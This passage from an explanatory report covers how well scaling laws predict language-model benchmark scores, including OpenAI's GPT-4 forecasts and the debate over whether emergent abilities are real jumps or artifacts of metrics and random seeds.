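Suppose guessing gives 25%, the ceiling is 90%, $L_0$ is 2.00 and $s$ is 20. A model with a forecast loss of 2.00 is then predicted to score 57.5%. If its real loss is 0.03 higher or lower, it scores 48% or 67% respectively. An error of that size is normal, since it is 1.5% of the loss, about the average error of Chinchilla's formula on the largest models that Videau and colleagues held out. Any error in the curve that converts loss to score adds to the uncertainty.

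At any loss above 2.2, scores on this curve stay within little more than a percentage point of chance, so a developer whose small models all have losses that high cannot tell at what loss scores will start to rise.

### What OpenAI predicted for GPT-4

The best-known forecasts of this kind are in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of smaller models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without looking at partial results, the company very accurately predicted the model's final loss on a body of its own code that was not in the training data.

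OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would pass problems from HumanEval, a benchmark in which a model writes short Python functions. For this it used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and it skipped the loss and related the pass rate directly to compute $C$:

$$-\mathrm{E}\left[\ln(\text{pass rate})\right] = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

$\mathrm{E}$ is the average over problems. Suppose the left side is 2.3 for a small model, which corresponds to a typical pass rate (a geometric mean) of 10%. If each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the left side by 0.6, three successive increases raise the typical pass rate to 25%, 44% and 61%. The gains first grow and then shrink, so the formula can describe an S-shaped curve with only two constants.

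The logarithm of zero is infinite, so the formula only works on problems that even the small models sometimes solve. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. It published the curve for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. It reported that the other predictions were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

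These predictions are strong evidence because OpenAI registered them before training ended and they covered a thousandfold increase in compute. But they left out the hardest problems, and a new ability would show up in problems that small models never solve. OpenAI also published the forecasts together with the results, so outsiders cannot check whether it made other forecasts that failed.

OpenAI's example of an ability that remained hard to predict was Hindsight Neglect, a task in which the model judges whether a bet was worth taking. Suppose a player has a 90% chance of losing ten dollars and a 10% chance of winning fifty. The bet loses four dollars on average, so taking it was a mistake even if the player wins. The prompt begins with several solved examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost. A model that copies this pattern judges the bet by its outcome and gets the question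 wrong.

Before GPT-4, larger models did worse on this task than smaller ones, which is called inverse scaling. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, this may happen when a wrong answer is a more likely continuation of the text than the right one, so larger, more confident models choose it more consistently. GPT-4 reversed the trend, and *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) had reported similar reversals in other models. Extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a lower score for GPT-4.

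### How many tasks follow a predictable curve

The company that built GPT-4 chose which of its forecasts to publish. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined a broader set of tasks, using results that Gadre and colleagues had published in 2024 for 46 tasks. They checked whether each task's score followed a straight line when plotted against a transformed version of the loss, such as its exponential. Only 18 tasks (39%) did. They sorted all 46 into six kinds of curve.

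| Kind of curve | Score as the loss falls | Difficulty for a forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Improves along a straight line after the transformation | The line may not continue |
| Inverse | Gets worse | The trend may reverse in larger models |
| Nonmonotonic | Changes direction | Small models can show the wrong direction |
| Noisy | Improves, with wide scatter | Any single forecast may be far off |
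| Trendless | Shows no clear pattern | There is nothing to extrapolate |
| Breakthrough | Stays low, then rises steeply along an S-shaped curve | Small models don't show where the rise begins |

The 39% is the share of tasks whose existing results fit a line closely, so it doesn't show that those 18 tasks would have stayed on their lines in larger models. But it also counts the breakthrough tasks as failures, even though an S-shaped curve describes them well and many forecasters fit such curves.

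Some trends also depended on the text used to measure the loss. To compare models trained on different collections, researchers measure their losses on one shared text, called validation text. Gadre and colleagues trained some models on C4, a collection of web pages, and others on RedPajama, a broader mixture. On HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a short description, both groups followed the same curve when the validation text was C4. When it was program code, the C4 models seemed much better at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of questions asked in conversation, the RedPajama models looked better when the validation text was web pages, but the C4 models looked better when it was code.

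The models and their scores were the same in both comparisons. The probable cause is that RedPajama contains program code and C4 has very little, so a model trained on RedPajama can reach a given loss on code while still fairly weak at other things.

Lourie and colleagues then compared ten tasks that also appeared in a 2025 study by Magnusson and colleagues. Three behaved differently in the two studies. Scores on MMLU rose in both, but with very different shapes and amounts of scatter. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in the 2024 results but followed a clean curve in the 2025 ones. The two studies gave the models different numbers of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend over the wider range of losses in the 2024 results, but the 2025 models covered too narrow a range to show it, so a forecaster who had only those models would have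 missed it.

Lourie and colleagues present this as a finding about current practice. They point out that neural networks were once notoriously difficult to train, but training them became routine as researchers learned how to set them up. They think the same could happen with downstream scaling laws. They also caution that they may have missed biases that the two studies share.

### The problem with multiple-choice scores

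The curves are irregular partly because of how researchers score multiple-choice tests. They usually count the option that the model gives the highest probability as its choice. The loss on the right answer depends only on that answer's probability, but the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers.

| Question | Small model: right answer | Small model: likeliest wrong answer | Large model: right answer | Large model: likeliest wrong answer |
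|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The large model gives every right answer a higher probability than the small model. The average probability of the right answers rises from 0.20 to 0.40, and their average loss falls from 1.71 to 0.94. But accuracy falls from 67% to 33%, because the small model gets the first two questions right and the large model gets only the third. On the first two questions, the right answer and the competing wrong option both gained probability, while words that were not among the options lost it.

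Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how much the scoring method matters in five families of models on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the rank correlation between the models' training compute and their scores. This correlation is 1 if more compute always gives a better score and 0 if there is no relation. On ARC Challenge, a science test, it was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the probability of the right answer. It was that high for only 40% of questions when they divided this probability by the total for all the answers offered. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the relation further.

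A longer test doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Random measurement errors tend to cancel over many questions, but Schaeffer and colleagues point out that shifts in probability among wrong answers may not, because a shift affects accuracy only when a wrong answer has enough probability to compete with the right one. They suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong answer to every question. That would be hard, because for any given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

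### Equal loss and equal ability

In one sense, models with the same loss have the same abilities. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of models saved during training). They plotted each model's loss on general text against its loss on the right answers to nine tests, then changed parts of the training recipe and checked whether the curve moved.

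Model size and training settings had little or no effect on the curve relating training loss to test loss. For the most part, changing how text was split into tokens also had little effect, as did replacing the transformer with Mamba, a very different network design. Changing the pretraining text moved the curve a long way, and removing duplicates from one collection moved it slightly. Two models that learn from the same text and reach the same training loss should therefore have nearly the same test loss, even if one is much larger.

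This result is limited because Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the loss only on right answers, which leaves out the wrong answers that make accuracy so irregular. One of their Mamba models followed the curve for ARC Challenge closely but never did better than guessing. A forecaster could have predicted its loss on that test very well without knowing when it would start to answer correctly.

The condition about the text matters a great deal because companies train on different collections. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their loss on ordinary web text. The rank correlation with the models' scores on six hard benchmarks was only 0.36. They then measured, token by token, how closely each model would have followed worked solutions written by strong models, and combined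 these measurements using scores on other benchmarks. That raised the correlation to 0.81. Loss on ordinary text may be an excellent way to compare one company's designs, but it is a poor way to predict which company's model is better at competition mathematics.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, rely on the relation for that second purpose, with the pretraining text held fixed. They also found that a developer can easily miss a scaling law in small models. In models with 4 million to 34 million parameters, they saw no law when they tried four combinations of training settings at each scale. With 64 combinations they saw one clearly but could not extrapolate it well, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Poorly chosen settings may therefore explain some of the irregularity in earlier work on small models.

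### Forecasts with smaller errors

Researchers at Apple disputed the view that task scores are unpredictable. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, left out the loss and fitted accuracy $Q$ directly to compute:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

This is close to OpenAI's formula for HumanEval, but it takes the logarithm of the average score, whereas OpenAI averaged the logarithms. It can therefore include problems that a model never solves. For multiple-choice tests, accuracy is first rescaled so that random guessing scores zero. With four options, for example, a raw score of 40% becomes 20%.

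Krajewski and colleagues trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, using 20 tokens per parameter, and fitted the formula to runs of up to $6\times10^{21}$ FLOP. They then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute on twelve benchmarks. The error averaged two percentage points, ranging from half a point on a science test to 5.6 points on school mathematics problems. The two-step method's errors were about three times as large. They attribute this to the second step magnifying errors in the predicted loss.

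On the six multiple-choice tests where a model ranks the options, the error was never above three points. Shifts among the wrong answers evidently had little effect on the totals when the data and training recipe stayed fixed. This is consistent with the finding that only 39% of tasks are predictable, because Krajewski and colleagues chose twelve popular benchmarks and fitted their formula only to runs that scored at least five points above guessing. When they trained models on web pages alone, scores in mathematics and programming stayed at chance. They tested the models straight after pretraining and say that later training could change the curves.

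*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a small neural network instead of a formula. The network was trained on 9,504 histories of a task score, taken from 144 training runs. It forecasts the scores for the last four-fifths of a new run from the scores in the first fifth and the probabilities that the model being trained gives to individual tokens.

The network's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the logistic curve described earlier. The logistic curve had an advantage, because Hu and colleagues gave it the true future loss, which a real forecaster would have to predict. About 90% of the improvement came from replacing the curve with a network that used the history of scores, and the rest came from the token probabilities. The network also did well on tasks it had not seen in training, and its 80% ranges contained the true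 score 77.6% of the time.

These results are useful for deciding whether to continue a training run, but less so for deciding whether to start one, because the method can predict scores only after the run has used a fifth of its compute. Hu and colleagues tested it only on classification tasks, in which the model chooses from fixed answers, and only on openly available models with up to 12 billion parameters.

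### Range and access

Several accurate forecasts of task scores extrapolate by fairly small factors, five for Hu and colleagues and 6.7 for Krajewski and colleagues. Patel and colleagues roughly halved the error of existing methods when extrapolating by a factor of 18. OpenAI extrapolated by a factor of a thousand, but on programming problems that much smaller models could already sometimes solve. Beyond these ranges, a developer can predict the loss with some confidence, but can predict the score only for tasks where scores have followed a predictable trend so far.

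All of these forecasts require either a series of smaller models trained the same way or checkpoints from the training run itself. Usually only the developer of a commercial model has these. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size, training compute or data, citing competition and safety, so outsiders could not have repeated its forecasts.

Outsiders can make a less specific estimate from models whose parameters anyone can download. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores for about 7,000 such models, most of which had been trained further by many different developers. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a curve showing the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute should fall below. At $10^{24}$ FLOP, less than twice what Chinchilla used, that score is 83% on a test of following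 instructions, 54% on hard mathematics problems and 42% on GPQA.

The curves were fitted to one period's models and tested on models from the next few months. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. That margin is wide, because it allows up to 4% of new models above the curve, twice the intended 2%. In mathematics, the curve kept rising as developers got higher scores from the same pretraining compute.

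Zhang and colleagues made these comparisons only at levels of compute that the older models had already reached. An outsider can use such a curve to judge what a company could achieve with a known amount of compute and current methods. If a model is trained with ten times more compute than any before it, the company training it probably has the best forecast of its scores.

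## Emergence as a jump in a benchmark score

Since about 2022, AI researchers have often used "emergent" for abilities whose scores are flat in small models and rise steeply in larger ones, a pattern Lourie and colleagues called a breakthrough curve. The word already had other meanings, and people who argue about AI sometimes switch from one meaning to another.

### Four meanings of the word

The broadest meaning of "emergence" comes from the study of complex systems. In a 1972 essay, *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson argued that large collections of particles have properties that nobody could predict by simply extrapolating from a few of them. In this sense, a property is emergent if a whole has it but its parts do not. The behaviour of an ant colony is an example, but CSET points out that it is hard to think of a system without such properties.

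Researchers also call an ability emergent when a model learned it without anyone designing it. In this sense, everything a language model can do is emergent, including its grammar. In most other areas of computer science, emergent behaviour tends to mean a bug, something a program does that its designers never intended.

Most of the current debate is about abilities that larger models have, smaller ones lack and nobody could have forecast. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined emergence this way in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They added that the score typically stays near random up to some threshold of scale and then climbs well above random.

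Three-digit addition shows how much these meanings differ. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of such sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. The ability is emergent in Anderson's sense because no single parameter can add, but so is addition on a pocket calculator, since no single transistor can add either. The language model's ability is also emergent in the sense of being learned, because nobody programmed the model to add, whereas an engineer designed the calculator's circuit. It is not emergent in the sense of being a bug, since the sums are correct. It meets Wei and colleagues' definition only if nobody could have predicted the 80% from the two smaller models. If the three scores had been 20%, 40% and 60%, addition would not meet their definition, but its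 status under the other three meanings would not change.

Rylan Schaeffer, the best-known critic of claims about emergence, mixed two of these meanings when he told Stanford HAI, his university's AI institute, that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". That phrase describes emergence in Anderson's sense, but Schaeffer's research was about sudden jumps in scores. Berti and colleagues point out that a steep benchmark curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in Anderson's sense. To establish that kind of emergence, researchers would have to look inside the network for a simpler mechanism that explains the behaviour.

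### The evidence for jumps

Wei and colleagues ran few new experiments and mainly collected published results in which a model family stayed near chance until it reached a certain size. They also counted a technique as emergent if it only began to help at a certain size, as prompting a model to reason step by step did. The table gives some of their examples. LaMDA and PaLM are language models from Google.

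| Ability | Model family | Parameters where it appears | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, with the working written out | LaMDA | 40 million | $9\times10^{19}$ |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | $2\times10^{22}$ |
| School mathematics problems, with step-by-step prompting | LaMDA | 68 billion | $1\times10^{23}$ |
| MMLU exam questions | GPT-3 | 175 billion | $3\times10^{23}$ |
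| Truthful answers to misleading questions | Gopher | 280 billion | $5\times10^{23}$ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | $2.5\times10^{24}$ |

The compute at which the jump occurs varies by a factor of nearly 30,000 across abilities, so there is no general threshold at which models become capable. The threshold for a single ability can also change. The 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA did not, though it had fewer parameters and less training compute than the largest version of either. Models at first seemed to need 68 billion parameters to follow written instructions, but other teams soon got similar behaviour from models with 11 billion and then 1.3 billion.

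Wei and colleagues also went through BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Two of them sorted 210 tasks by hand and judged 67 to be emergent and 58 to improve smoothly. On another 45, no model beat chance. The remaining 40 fitted none of these groups, for instance because the results were too noisy. Emergent tasks were relatively common in analogical reasoning and truthfulness but, to the researchers' surprise, not in arithmetic, so nobody could have guessed from a task's subject whether its score would jump.

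These results are weaker evidence of sudden change than they look, because the model families had large gaps in compute between one size and the next. GPT-3's largest version used about 14 times the compute of the second-largest. On MMLU, Gopher and Chinchilla rose from chance level to well above it between their second-largest and largest versions, but compute grew 43-fold in one family and 66-fold in the other. With no models in between, the scores can't show whether performance rose steadily or jumped.

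The word-meaning task is better evidence that researchers failed to predict an ability. The largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance on it with one example. GPT-3's developers suggested that the network design or the training objective might be the cause, and proposed trying a different design at a similar size. PaLM later beat chance without any such change, mainly because it was bigger.

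### Measuring the shape of a curve

BIG-bench's developers replaced judgements by eye with two scores. Let $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_n$ be the task scores of a family's models, from smallest to largest. The overall improvement $I$ is the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the lowest score belongs to the larger model of the two. Linearity and breakthroughness both divide $I$ by a typical step between neighbouring models:

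$$\text{Linearity} = \frac{I}{\sqrt{\text{mean}\left[(y_i - y_{i-1})^2\right]}}$$

$$\text{Breakthroughness} = \frac{I}{\sqrt{\text{median}\left[(y_i - y_{i-1})^2\right]}}$$

One large step raises the mean a lot but barely affects the median. Suppose five models score 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Every step is 20, so linearity and breakthroughness both equal 80/20, or 4. If the scores are 10, 11, 12, 13 and 90, the improvement is still 80, but linearity falls to about 2 and breakthroughness rises to 80.

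Breakthroughness is unreliable when small models score near chance, because the median step is then mostly noise. Changing the scores to 10, 10.5, 11, 11.5 and 90 doubles it to 160, although the second curve does not look twice as sudden. The formulas also take account of the models' order but not their sizes, so a step between two models counts the same whether the larger used twice the compute or 66 times as much.

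### The mirage argument

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the way researchers score a task can by itself produce a jump in the score.

1. As models in a family get larger, their loss on each token of the right answer falls smoothly.
2. The probability of producing each right token therefore rises smoothly.
3. Common metrics distort this rise. Exact match gives credit only if every token is right, and a multiple-choice grade gives none for a right option that comes a close second.
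4. Small test sets make low success rates look like zero, and there are too few large models to fill in the rest of the curve.
5. A score can therefore stay flat and then jump without any sudden change in the models.

For exact match, the distortion follows from a short calculation. If a model's loss per token is $\ell$, the probability of a right token is $p = e^{-\ell}$. If an answer has $n$ tokens and errors are independent, the probability that the whole answer is right is

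$$\text{exact match} = p^{\,n}$$

The average number of wrong tokens, by contrast, is $n(1-p)$, which changes in a straight line with $p$. For an answer of ten tokens:

| Probability that each token is right | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers wholly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.357 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.1 | 90% |

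Raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 removes two wrong tokens per answer, as does raising it from 0.7 to 0.9, but the first step raises the exact-match score by less than three points and the second by 32. On a test of 100 questions, the model in the top row would score zero about nine times in ten, and a researcher might conclude that it had no ability at all.

The calculation is correct, so the argument depends on how well its assumptions fit real tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that errors are not independent. When adding numbers, for example, a missed carry can make more than one digit wrong. Errors that occur together weaken the effect, and if every answer were wholly right or wholly wrong, exact match would rise no faster than $p$.

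On a multiple-choice question with two options, raising the probability a model gives the right one from 0.45 to 0.55 changes its score on that question from zero to one. The average score across a test jumps only if many questions cross 0.5 at about the same model size; otherwise it rises gradually.

The argument depends most on premise 1. Scaling laws show that loss falls smoothly on average over huge amounts of text, but an average can be smooth while the loss on one rare kind of problem drops suddenly. Wei and colleagues had checked six BIG-bench tasks and found that, on all six, LaMDA's loss improved at sizes where the usual score was still near chance. They had also warned that exact match "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". They did not think this was the full explanation, because it did not explain why the score began to rise sharply at the size it did.

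### Three tests

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the argument on four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, by having them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Under exact match, performance on the longer answers rose sharply with model size. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer, and the improvement looked smooth. They also generated more test questions, which showed that even the smallest model did better than chance. As the formula predicts, accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer.

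Berti and colleagues object that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. If the right sum is 9,724, an answer of 2,724 is only one digit off but wrong by 7,000. That is true, but the argument works with any quantity that improves smoothly and can be used to calculate accuracy. Their other complaints are more serious. The chart of accuracy with extra questions has a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% look modest. Schaeffer and colleagues also reported only that the results matched their formula "qualitatively", with no statistical test. With four models, the largest 26 times the size of the next, there is little basis for calling any curve smooth.

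The second test used published BIG-bench results. If jumps come from the metric, they should cluster under a few metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated an "emergence score", which has the same formula as breakthroughness, and found possible jumps under at most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics. In Wei's hand-labelled list, jumps appeared under only four metrics, and more than 92% of the jumps were under exact match or the multiple-choice grade.

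The first of these figures depends on the threshold for counting a result as a jump, which Berti and colleagues report was a score above 100. A result in which four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% gets only 8.5. The 92% from the hand-labelled list doesn't depend on that threshold, but it means little without the share of all results that used those two metrics, because a popular metric will show many jumps simply because people use it often.

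In a more direct check, Schaeffer and colleagues took the tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice grade had jumped and measured performance with the Brier score instead. This score is the squared error of the probabilities the model gives to the options. The jumps disappeared, though Berti and colleagues count only three tasks where this happened.

For the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of any. They trained small networks that compress a picture and rebuild it, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the pictures rebuilt with an error below a chosen cutoff, an "ability" suddenly appeared. They got the same effect in networks that recognise handwritten characters when they gave credit only for getting every character in a set right. This proves that a metric can create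 a jump out of smooth progress, but it cannot show how many of the jumps in language models came about that way.

Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that language models may well have emergent abilities and that only some of the earlier claims appeared to be mirages. According to CSET, the science committee of the US House of Representatives went further and wrote that "rigorous statistical analysis" had debunked the paper by Wei and colleagues.

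### Replies to the argument

One reply is that people often need the whole answer to be right. A program with one wrong line may not run, and a proof with one false step is invalid. The Windows on Theory blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* compares such tasks to a one-metre hurdle. As an athlete trains, the height of the jump increases gradually, but the chance of clearing the hurdle goes from almost nothing to almost certain over a short period. Schaeffer and colleagues do not deny this, and CSET notes that all-or-nothing metrics may matter more in practice.

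Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, estimated how much more scale a model needs when every part of an answer must be right. If the chance of an error in each part falls as model scale to the power $-\alpha$, an answer with $k$ parts needs up to $k^{1/\alpha}$ times the scale that a one-part answer needs to reach the same reliability. With ten parts and $\alpha = 0.5$, that is 100 times the scale. They also gave a range of recent models a task that required several fields to be right at once. The exact-match score stayed near zero until one model succeeded, while a score with partial credit rose smoothly. The effect therefore occurs in recent models as well as those of 2020, although they designed the task to bring it out.

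Wei and colleagues had already offered a different reply, that jumps still appeared on three tasks where models write out an answer and the metric gives partial credit. But a metric can give partial credit without being smooth, which weakens this reply. One of the metrics they used, BLEU, compares runs of up to four words with a reference answer, and a text with no matching run of four can score zero even if most of its words are right. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, BLEU also fell sharply as the error rate per token rose slightly.

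The strongest reply is that Schaeffer and colleagues chose their smooth metrics after the jumps had happened. To forecast a new jump, a developer would need to know in advance which smooth quantity to track and how it determines success. That is easy for addition, where the answer is a string of digits. CSET contrasts addition with an experiment by the RAND Corporation, in which teams with and without a language model spent hundreds of hours planning biological attacks so that researchers could compare the plans. No obvious smooth metric would show at what scale a model starts to make such plans significantly better.

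A larger test can reveal a small model's ability only if the model's success rate is not too low. If the model gets one answer in a thousand right, a test of about 3,000 questions will almost certainly show at least one success, and a developer can then track the rate as it grows. But if an answer has 100 tokens and the model gets each right half the time, its success rate is about one in $10^{30}$, which is too low for any test to detect. The developer would have to measure the probability the model gives to each correct token instead, which requires a known correct answer.

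### Sharpness and unpredictability

Schaeffer and colleagues identified two properties in claims of emergence. An ability is sharp if it seems to appear almost at once as models grow, and unpredictable if nobody can foresee the model size at which it will appear. Wei and colleagues tended to treat the two as one, reasoning that nobody can forecast an ability from the performance of small models that lack it. That follows only if the forecaster extrapolates the score itself and has no other evidence.

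Sharpness and unpredictability can occur separately. The curve for the ten-token answer is sharp, but anyone who knows how $p$ will grow can calculate it in advance. A noisy score that drifts upwards is hard to forecast, though its rise is gradual.

The mirage argument is a good answer to the claim that sharp jumps in scores reflect sharp changes in the models. It also counters the claim that the jumps are unpredictable, but only where someone can forecast the underlying quantity, and even then the predicted score may be imprecise. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens and a developer expects the next model to get each one right with a probability $p$ between 0.93 and 0.97. That forecast of $p$ is precise, but the predicted exact-match score ranges from 23% to 54%.

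The argument also does not apply where premise 1 fails and the smooth metric itself jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports such a jump in the probability of right answers on exam questions.

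## Jumps that remain when the measure is continuous

Changing the metric removes a jump if the old score was hiding gradual progress. Researchers have reported two patterns in which the jump remains. In one, the continuous metric also stays at guessing level before it starts to climb. In the other, training runs either clearly succeed or clearly fail, with almost none in between. Rescaling the score may narrow the gap between these two groups, but the gap will still contain almost no runs.

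### Thresholds in the loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, tracks models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters as they train on up to three trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, and two sets of school mathematics problems, one in English and one in Chinese. On these, models of all three sizes did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually.

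Du and colleagues repeated the two exam tests with continuous metrics. The probability of the right option stayed at guessing level until the same threshold. The Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities, began to improve earlier, but it can improve even when a model is no better than chance at picking the right option. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its probability on a random option has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives every option a quarter has 0.75. A model can therefore halve its score just by spreading its probability more evenly. Only a score below 0.75 shows that a model does better than guessing, and the models' scores fell below that level at the threshold. This is a reason for caution about the LaMDA tasks on which jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score.

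In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used different models and also found that the probability of right answers on MMLU and CommonsenseQA stayed flat and then rose.

Wei and colleagues had defined emergence by model size. Du and colleagues replaced size with loss, so an ability is emergent if models with a lower pretraining loss have it and models with a higher loss do not. If $\eta$ is the threshold and guessing counts as zero, the score is

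$$S(L) = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $f$ rises as the loss falls. Under this definition, an ability has no fixed model size. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a threshold of 2.2 applied to models that follow the refitted Chinchilla formula. A model that reads 50 billion tokens would need about 19 billion parameters to reach it. With 300 billion tokens it would need 2.8 billion, and with 1.4 trillion only 1.5 billion. The new definition thus has no trouble with a case that embarrassed the old one, in which a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3, with 175 billion, on MMLU.

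The threshold of 2.2 holds only for one collection of text and one way of splitting it into tokens, so nobody can use it to infer the abilities of another company's model from that model's loss. The curve also bends at the threshold rather than jumping, because scores climb gradually as loss falls further. The bend is still a problem for forecasters, because they can't tell where it lies from the scores of models whose loss is above the threshold.

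### Chance differences between training runs

A training run starts from random parameters and usually processes its text in random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. Most charts of score against size show one run per size, which hides any differences between seeds.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 200 small transformers at each of a range of sizes to add numbers with up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The models wrote their answers backwards and were given hints marking each digit's position, because earlier work had shown that this makes longer sums possible. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that mostly failed the test and one that mostly succeeded. The most common accuracy jumped at a certain size, while average accuracy and the share of runs that got more than 20% of the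 sums right rose much more gradually.

A steadily rising chance of success can look like a jump. Suppose, for example, that a successful run scores 90% and a failed one 5%.

| Relative model size | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a run succeeds | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Average score over many runs | 13.5% | 30.5% | 47.5% | 64.5% | 81.5% |
| One possible result with a single run per size | 5% | 5% | 5% | 90% | 90% |

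A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump from 5% to 90%, though nothing special happens at any size. The researcher also has a 41% chance of seeing some larger model do worse than a smaller one. Zhao and colleagues found a real case of this in a counting task, where wider models did worse on average over a range of sizes because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving. Some reports of inverse scaling may have the same cause.

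To check that exact match had not created the clusters, they used a continuous error. For each sum $x$ in the test set $X$, they took the highest loss on any token of the answer, then averaged over all the sums:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\max_i \ell_i(x)$$

Here $\ell_i(x)$ is the loss on token $i$. They used the maximum because a single wrong digit makes the whole sum wrong, and an average over 40 digits would hide it. The error changes smoothly if the loss on each token does, yet the runs still formed two clusters.

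There was also one genuine threshold, at three layers or two attention heads per layer, where highly successful runs abruptly appeared. Most runs began to succeed only at larger sizes, so the visible jump in a typical run came after the task became learnable.

Because training a large model from scratch hundreds of times costs too much, Zhao and colleagues took two already trained Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers. They then trained 80 such copies on each mixture of news text and MMLU practice questions, although an appendix gives 20 for the larger model's mixtures. When practice questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies of the smaller model scored near zero, which is worse than guessing, because they did not answer with one of the options. At 10% practice questions, some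 copies scored near zero and the others scored 25% or more. Above 20% practice questions, all copies scored around the guessing level or higher. The larger model's copies all did so with only 10% practice questions.

The loss on the right answers was clustered too. At the 10% share, a split that clear would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand if there were only one cluster. The training loss, by contrast, formed a single smooth hump.

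The clusters differ mostly in whether a copy replies in the required format, which is a modest ability. The copies also kept their other pretrained layers, so the experiment shows how a model relearns a damaged skill, which may differ from how a new model learns it. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained models from scratch to turn statements into questions. The right answer for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" is "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", but a model that moves the first auxiliary verb produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Models with three layers scored around 70%. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored zero because they had learned the wrong rule and applied it consistently.

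Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, avoided partial reinitialisation by using models from the open Pythia family. They studied five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten complete training runs at each. The task was to continue a repeated string. Some runs at the smallest sizes never learned it, but all ten did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. So for an easy task, luck stops mattering at a fairly small size. Whether it still matters for hard tasks in the largest models is unknown, because developers usually train such a model only once. If it does, researchers could at best use experiments on small models to estimate the probability that the next model will have a given ability.

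### Jumps during a single training run

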